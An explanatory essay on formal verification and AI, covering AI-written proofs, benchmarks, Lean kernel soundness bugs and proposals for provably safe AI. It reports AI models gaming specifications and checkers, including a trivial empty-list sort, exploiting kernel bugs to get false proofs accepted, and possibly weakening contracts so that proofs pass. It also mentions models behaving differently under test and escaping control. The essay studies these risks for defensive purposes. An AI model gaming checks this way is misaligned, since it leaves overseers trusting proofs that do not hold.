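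But an error of just under 1% could be ten million times larger than the limit in Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in 10⁹ hours. They note that a developer can calculate the required number of samples in advance, but they don't give it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the sampling margin, estimating a probability to within t with 99% confidence takes about 2.3/t² inputs. For t = 0.01, that is 23,000. For t = 10⁻⁹, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73 years at a billion inputs a second. The limit is also per hour, while the tools estimate a probability per input, and a braking system processes many images an hour.

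Assuming a normal distribution is not a safe way to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event from a few thousand samples. Such an event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where the samples provide almost no evidence that the distribution still fits. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normally distributed. They report no measured certificate for the braking system.

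Their claim that formal methods can't handle networks of more than a few thousand units is out of date, because VNN-COMP tools have verified narrow robustness properties of much larger ones. But they are right that nobody can prove that a large vision network recognises pedestrians in general.

Sampling and proof can support different parts of one system. In the braking car, the proof about switching holds however often the network makes mistakes, so the maker can use a measured error rate of 1% mainly to estimate how often the fallback might interrupt a journey. If the monitor needs a second network to detect the obstacle, that network's error rate becomes part of the safety case, and neither sampling nor proof can yet show that the network meets a limit of one failure in 10⁹ hours.

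## Using AI to write code together with its proof

A large language model is a neural network too, and nobody can prove that it writes correct code. But the code it writes is an ordinary program, so engineers can verify it with the same methods they use for human-written code. If the model also writes a proof, a proof checker can reject code whose proof is invalid before the software runs.

### The working loop

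The work usually goes in a loop:

1. A person writes the specification and fixes it.
2. The model proposes code, together with the invariants and other steps of a proof.
3. The checker accepts the proof or returns an error message.
4. The model uses the message to revise its work and submits it again, until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

Different tools require the model to write different things. *AlgoVeri* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models on the same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers, as SPARK does, and the model adds assertions and invariants that guide the solver but don't affect the running program. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The model writes a script of commands that build a proof, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the result.

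A sound checker gives the same result no matter who wrote the proof. CompCert already used this principle for assigning variables to registers: unproved code made the assignment, and a small proved checker confirmed it. If a model gets a proof wrong, the checker rejects it, and only computing time is lost. Tests offer less protection against an unreliable author, because a program written to pass particular tests can fail on every other input.

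The model must not be able to alter the specification or the checker, or leave gaps in the proof. Lean lets `sorry` stand in for a missing proof, so benchmarks count any answer that contains it as a failure.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output is in order, with no element larger than the next. This program meets the specification:

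```
sort(list):
    return []
```

The proof is trivial. An empty list has no neighbouring elements, so no two of them are out of order. A sound checker should accept it, since the statement is true. The engineer could add requirements one at a time, but most of the additions still leave room for a wrong answer:

| The specification requires that | Wrong output still allowed for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
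| the output is in order | [] |
| and it has as many elements as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| and every value in it comes from the input | [3, 3, 3] |
| and every value in the input appears in it | [1, 1, 3] |
| and each value appears as often as in the input | none |

The last requirement implies the three above it, so the finished specification needs only that requirement and the one that the list be in order. It doesn't limit running time, so a program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. For 20 different values there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion a second.

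A human programmer knows what sorting is for and would not return an empty list, so a specification written for people can leave a lot unsaid. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its program may settle on any program that the specification allows. The mathematician Terry Tao, quoted in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, says that AIs given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. He was talking about mathematical proofs, but returning an empty list is the same kind of behaviour.

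### Benchmarks that ask for the specification

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing specifications as well as code and proofs. The benchmark has 189 small programming tasks in Lean, with a median of nine lines of code. The paper calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all of them. This use of "sound" differs from its use for tools. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" is complete but not sound.

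One task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The right precondition is `k < size`. If a model wrote `k < size - 1`, the specification would be unsound, because a program that failed to remove the last element would satisfy it. With `k < size + 1`, the specification would be incomplete, because a correct program would have to remove an element that doesn't exist.

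To score a specification, Ye and colleagues compared it with a reference that people had checked. They first tried to prove that the two agreed, and used tests if the proof attempt was inconclusive. A developer who has only a requirement in English has no such reference. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, had these results with one attempt per task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write code that passes the tests | 72.6% |
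| Write a sound and complete specification | 52.3% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 4.9% |
| Do all three, starting from a description | 3.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in proofs, proved 11.2% in one attempt. With up to 64 rounds of error messages from Lean, the best result rose to 20.1%. Using these messages to revise a proof worked better than making the same number of fresh attempts, which supports the loop's design.

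A model wrote better code when it was given the correct specification, but seeing the correct code hardly helped it write a specification and sometimes made the result worse. This suggests that AI may struggle to read old software and work out what it was supposed to do.

### Benchmarks that give the specification

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, collected 500 theorems from 23 open-source verification projects, including proofs about compilers and protocols. The model receives each theorem as its authors stated it and only has to prove it. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project. The general-purpose models had eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three rounds of repair:

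| Model | Given only the relevant parts of the project | Given the whole project, or as much as fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The middle column favours the models, because the researchers used the existing human proof to pick out the relevant parts. Even with this help, Gemini-3-Pro proved only about 18% of the theorems on the two largest projects. Goedel-Prover-V2 came last although it had led on Verina, which suggests that skill at standard mathematics doesn't carry over well to a project with its own definitions. However, the researchers gave it no repair rounds, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Another specialised system, Aristotle, proved 69% of an easier set of 100 theorems, compared with 65% for Gemini-3-Pro.

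The two benchmarks gave models different numbers of attempts, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure progress. AI companies have since released stronger models than those tested, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what current models can do.

### A compression library, translated and proved

According to the slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a general-purpose AI translated the C compression library zlib into Lean early in 2026. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect at the non-profit that develops it, so he has an interest in the result. But the code and proofs are public, and a sceptic soon tested them.

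One of the main theorems states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. By itself this is another weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The project also has proofs about parts of the compression format, and the test suite gives some evidence that the program compresses data. The proofs apply only to the new Lean program, not to the original C library.

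kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, and had the agent attack it over a weekend. In about 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. It didn't check the content size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could make the program request several exabytes of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, so a program that requested an enormous amount got about 23 bytes. Yang and colleagues had also found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert.

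### Repairing an old SPARK proof

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes using AI to maintain proofs. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some SPARK code that moves data securely between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer complete the proof. He expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off.

Ochem gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original article about the proof. After a short discussion of strategy and a few hints, the agent worked for about an hour and completed the repair. He then asked it to make the proof easier for the prover, and the agent cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. Running the prover, rather than the AI, took most of the time.

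Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK, and he reports one success on a problem he chose. The problem was also favourable because the code was known to be correct and its assertions already contained the reasoning. With new code, an agent may be trying to prove something false.

Anyone who accepts such a repair should check that the agent changed only the steps of the proof. Weakening a contract, or telling GNATprove to accept a claim without proof, would also make the error messages disappear.

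### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The loop tolerates an untrusted author only if the checker is sound. In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out not to be.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for nearly a century.

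On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, although the copy used was a week old. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes de Moura's account of what went wrong.

The defect involved data types defined in terms of containers of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds and checks a simpler auxiliary type. If the container has a parameter that its contents never use, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel therefore never checked the expression supplied for that parameter and could accept an invalid one.

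An author could use such an expression to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so the kernel would then accept any theorem, including a safety property of a faulty program. Lean's normal input route would have caught the bad expression, but Lean also lets programs construct definitions and send them directly to the kernel. De Moura described the defect as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

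nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda failed to check that the expression named the right type of record. Whoever or whatever constructed the false proof had put an expression with exactly this fault in the place that the kernel ignored.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel repair, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

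On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the defect. An hour later, De Moura's team had a repair that makes the kernel check the parameters it had skipped. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day and advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. A public test for Lean checkers, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, now covers the defect. Of the 19 programs listed there, 15 reject the false proof, while an old version of the official kernel accepts it.

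According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knowingly used the bug to publicise his company, which uses a verified proof checker. He was not trying to deceive mathematicians for long, and people who reviewed the proof could see the cheat.

### Checkers under attack from a search

Like Lean, many proof assistants have had soundness bugs, including Isabelle, which seL4's proofs depend on (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). These bugs rarely mattered much, because an honest author has no reason to write the strange definitions that trigger them.

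Suppose an AI searches for anything the checker will accept, and it has written a faulty program whose fault the specification correctly rules out. No valid proof exists, so an attempt can succeed only by exploiting a defect in the checker. The more attempts the AI makes, the more likely it is to find one.

Several more defects turned up within weeks, most of them with the help of AI:

- Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released six days before the Collatz repair, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel.
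- Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August, fixed several more. In one case, the kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on what it had compared earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two false proofs from it. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.
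- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that version 4.33.1 still accepted a bogus proof of that theorem. The cause was a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes De Moura, who expected this to "keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. The same skill helps developers find and fix these bugs, but nobody knows how many are left.

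De Moura's postmortem concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each kernel. This holds for accidental errors, which would seldom trigger two rare, unrelated bugs at once. But a search can target a single proof that triggers both, as the Collatz search did. Checkers may also share mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

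Adding more independent checkers makes the search harder, and some researchers are trying to prove a Lean kernel correct. The August release also made the kernel recheck some rules it had previously generated and trusted. Exporting the finished proof as plain data and checking it in a separate process keeps the author's code from interfering. That would have stopped Hulin's bug but not the Collatz one.

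*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, on whether these defences will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. He expects AI companies to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which would also reward any exploit the models happen to find. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools, also expects AIs to cheat but thinks the result will look suspicious. For example, Lean immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof when it is written out as ordinary Lean text.

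The checker would matter even more for aircraft, because if a regulator accepted the reasoning in the Rockwell Collins study of proof certificates, a company would have to qualify the checker but not the AI. Brossard notes that anyone who had used Lean for evidence under DO-333 could not rely on those proofs until they had rechecked them with a repaired kernel. A machine can do the rechecking, whereas repeating a human review would take as long as the original.

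### The case for routine verification, and the replies

Proof has taken too much work for most software. The first proof of the seL4 microkernel took 11 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. If AI did nearly all of that work, developers could verify ordinary libraries, and they may need to, since AI is also making security holes much easier to find.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how much time AI saves in formalising mathematics. The old rule of thumb was 40 hours of work to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. He supposes that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page, so formalising a 166-page paper from OpenAI by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and hours of machine time are not comparable with hours of human work, but even without that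 factor, one person would have needed over three years of full-time work. It is less clear how much time AI would save for software, given how badly the mathematical prover did on VeriSoftBench.

A common reply is that proof was never the main difficulty. On Rockwell Collins's first processor, most of the hours went into the specifications, so most of the work would remain even if AI wrote every proof. AI can draft a specification, and it could usefully look for programs that satisfy the draft but are obviously wrong, like the empty-list sort. But somebody still has to decide what the software should do. No model could have deduced from the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements that a sentence was missing.

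Another objection is that people can't read the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's developers ran it through their checker and said they had "full confidence" in it. If the checker is sound, nobody needs to read the steps, but people do have to read the theorem and every definition it uses. For example, if a model defined "in order" by comparing each element with itself, every list would be in order. The theorem about sorting would look right, but a program that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it.

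AI could remove one of the main reasons for not having proofs by making them easier to maintain. Ochem's agent took an hour to do a repair he had put off for years. But he had written the original proof himself and knew what a good repair would look like. A team that has never understood its proofs will depend on an AI to repair them after every change. If the AI fails, the team may be unable to tell whether the proof needs another hint or the new code is wrong.

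## Whether general-purpose AI systems could be proved safe

A large language model that answers questions, writes programs and operates other software has no fixed task from which an engineer could derive a specification. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees for such systems have proposed proofs about the trained model itself, each output it produces, and the conventional software and hardware around it. A proof about one establishes little about the others. For example, a model with no proven properties can write a program that comes with a valid proof, and a verified operating system can run a model that gives dangerous advice.

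### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that powerful AI should act only through machines that check proofs. They start from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would build the same check into physical equipment. A DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety, a drone would not take off without one, and the chips that run AI would run only code that came with one.

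Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, so people could safely use the work of an AI they don't trust. This requires a sound proof checker, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel was found to be unsound. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect proofs about language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They would instead use neural networks to discover algorithms, then run those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof.

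*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro.

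Some researchers doubt that testing could give enough confidence that a general-purpose AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### A guarantee for one power line

An example with invented numbers shows how the three parts work together. A town draws its electricity through one line that can carry 100 megawatts (MW). A battery beside the town can add up to 20 MW when demand is high and recharge when demand is low. Every five minutes, an AI proposes how much the battery should supply. If the verifier rejects the proposal, a fallback disconnects a large factory and leaves the battery idle until the next decision.

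The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 MW. The world model consists of four assumptions:

- The town's demand rises by at most 3 MW between decisions.
- The meter's reading of demand is wrong by at most 1 MW.
- The battery supplies within 1 MW of the command, if it has enough energy stored.
- Disconnecting the factory works at once and keeps demand at or below 95 MW until the next decision.

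If the meter reads m and the AI proposes u, the line carries at most

(m + 1 + 3) − (u − 1) = m + 5 − u

before the next decision. The verifier accepts the proposal only if this is 100 or less and the battery holds enough energy for five minutes. When the meter reads 108 MW, the AI must propose at least 13 MW. If it proposes 10, the fallback takes over and the line carries at most 96 MW. Each five-minute period is therefore safe, and by induction so is any number of them.

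The guarantee is that if the four assumptions are true, the line never carries more than 100 MW, whatever the AI proposes. It doesn't cover how well the AI manages the battery, so an AI could satisfy the specification with useless proposals that keep the factory switched off.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, the property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so an ε of one in a million gives a probability of about 90% for the year. By the 3/t rule, supporting that ε by observation would take about 3 million periods without an error, or 28.5 years of records. The town would also still have to behave as it did when the records began.

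### Specifying harm

Unlike a power line, "harm" has no numerical limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every context. The power line's specification is at level 3, a handwritten rule for a limited property. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would have to cover who might follow the advice and what would happen to them, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

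One suggestion is to write the specification in logic but use a trained network to identify which real situations count as, say, an injury. That would make the network part of the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Proofs of such properties would be useful, but they would do little to help define harmful advice.

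Harm is hard to specify even when only software is involved. In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, one participant imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To prove the program harmless, its author would need to know every such bug in every system it might contact. Omohundro replied that his aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. Under that approach, engineers would prove that the server withstands any request, a property that formal methods can already express.

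The other side answered that an AI could build its own equipment somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". His eventual solution requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous.

### Models of people and biology

Dickson (2024) argues that the most serious AI risks involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough for a proof. One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser that must never make anything harmful. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack data about the body's starting state.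 Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and describes the necessary biology as wildly beyond the state of the art. A comment on Dickson's essay replies that the proposal was narrower, and that no model of the human body is needed to prove that a synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens. That is a good answer for those pathogens, but an AI that designed a new virus could still get it made.

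A more general worry is that the physics a proof relies on might be revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the next revision could make a safety proof irrelevant. Omohundro answered Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have sound models based on them. Another participant objected that nobody could use those laws to predict in detail how water freezes without ever having observed it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not let a verifier determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

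Advocates of proving AI systems safe have several replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can allow a set of behaviours, and the specification must then hold for all of them, as in the power line's model of demand. But the set must be small enough that some action is safe under every behaviour in it. If demand could jump by 50 MW in five minutes, the verifier would reject every proposal whenever the meter read more than 68 MW. Similarly, a chatbot could give hardly any advice if that advice had to be safe whatever its readers did with it.

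Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. A planner's model only has to be accurate for the plan it chooses, which isn't enough for a safety proof that must cover everything the system might do.

Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Engineers can then check them, as Ariane 5's engineers could have checked the range of one variable against the new trajectory. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and there may be no good way to check assumptions about human behaviour.

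Engineers could instead train a network to serve as the world model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a simplified symbolic model alongside the network, so that tools can analyse the symbolic model and measure its error. That would help in familiar situations, but the measured error is reliable only for conditions like those in which it was measured.

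### Tampering and faulty sensors

Suppose an attacker makes the town's meter read 10 MW too low. The verifier would apply its formula correctly, but the line could still carry 109 MW. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the buyer's machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which he doubts AI companies would accept.

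Supporters of provable safety propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the world model or monitor it during operation. For the power line, a second meter from a different maker would make the attack harder. These measures reduce the risk, but the proof still has to assume that they work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann also treats Dickson's question of whether the system in use is the one the proof covers as an open problem. She points to work on confidential computing and supply-chain security as a starting point.

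### Networks too large to verify

Current verifiers can't prove much about networks the size of a language model, even when somebody can state the property to be proved. Supporters of both proposals reply that verifiers don't need to. Nobody examined the AI that controls the battery, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept a guarantee even if the AI remains impossible to interpret. This is a good answer when a verifier can judge every output in time. It doesn't help with an open-ended conversation, where there is nothing precise to check the output against.

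Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that write verified software but says they are no substitute for other AI safety work. In his view, systems limited to writing verified software could not compete with generally capable AI, so developers would have a strong reason to release the more capable systems without proof that they are safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to do much of the work of verification. Omohundro cited experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and the AI-written Lean proofs of that year suggest that the forecast was reasonable. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon supply the models, measurements or specifications, and faster theorem proving does not address that doubt.

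### Verified AI as a middle position

Both sides cite *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. Dickson uses it as evidence that uncertainty about a system's surroundings hinders strong guarantees. Seshia later became one of Dalrymple's co-authors. The three researchers want to apply formal methods to systems with learned components, but they treat complete proof as one end of a range that also includes systematic testing and monitoring.

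For a car that brakes automatically when its camera network detects an obstacle, Seshia and colleagues would specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from whatever is ahead, rather than define what an obstacle looks like in pixels. An engineer can then work out which of the network's mistakes would break that rule, such as missing a nearby car, and which may not, such as briefly missing a distant one. Tools can search simulated scenes for the mistakes that break the rule, and developers can retrain the network on what the search finds.

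They handle the world model in a similar way. A tool searches for the weakest assumptions about a system's surroundings that guarantee the specification, preferably ones that sensors can check during operation, so engineers don't have to describe the surroundings in full. For the power line, software could monitor whether demand rises by more than 3 MW in five minutes and alert an operator before the model is badly wrong. This combines well with runtime assurance. The approach gives less assurance than Tegmark and Omohundro hope for, since a search that finds no failure is not a proof, but engineers can use it now on systems whose purpose they can state.

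### What has been proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input affects the result. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, with a single attention layer, to return the largest number in a short list. They then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, meaning the fraction of all possible lists for which a network gives the right answer.

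There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the network works. The network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof can bound the other numbers' effect on the result without running every list. The group compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, and the bounds improved when the explanation of the network was more accurate.

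The main obstacle was small errors in the weights with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances add up. The problem may be worse in larger networks, where such errors can build up over many more layers. Testing every input isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten fragments.

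Other results on transformers are also narrow. The VNN-COMP proofs cover only small vision transformers and, in safeNLP, a small classifier attached to a language model. Nobody appears to have proved a comparable property of a full-size language model, let alone that such a model never deceives its users.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting an algorithm from a neural network and verifying that instead of the network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic tool to extract the learned algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so it is useful only if people run that algorithm in place of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is unknown whether anyone could extract a language model's abilities in the same way.

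Proofs about individual outputs have gone further. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, presented at a 2025 conference, describes a transformer trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. A checker can confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no larger common divisor exists. The checker rejects every wrong answer, on every input and from any model. The rate at which the model's answers pass, however, is only an average over the inputs.

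The same division applies to AI-written programs with proofs, and would apply to the battery. These methods work for any output that someone can write a specification for and a checker can check in time, but most of what people ask a chatbot for doesn't meet those conditions.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. David Dalrymple, who designed it, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded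 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on guarantees for applications.

The plan changed in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for, so the agency cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money into verification tools. It also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this round had depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did.

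Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the new plan in May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. The projects range from software that contains AI agents to code on Android devices. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and plans for a separate team to attack each verified system.

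Few results are available yet. The application ARIA describes in most detail is the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and is now working with companies to test its tools. ARIA does not report a finished controller with a proof. The eight cybersecurity projects are recent, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

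ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, not to a finding that world models are impossible. Even so, the programme has moved towards the kind of work that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds thought worthwhile, which is proving properties of conventional software. Existing methods can do this, as seL4 shows. If the proof's assumptions hold, a verified kernel could confine even a very capable AI agent to the channels its operators have allowed. The proof would not cover what the agent sends through those channels or what people do after reading it.
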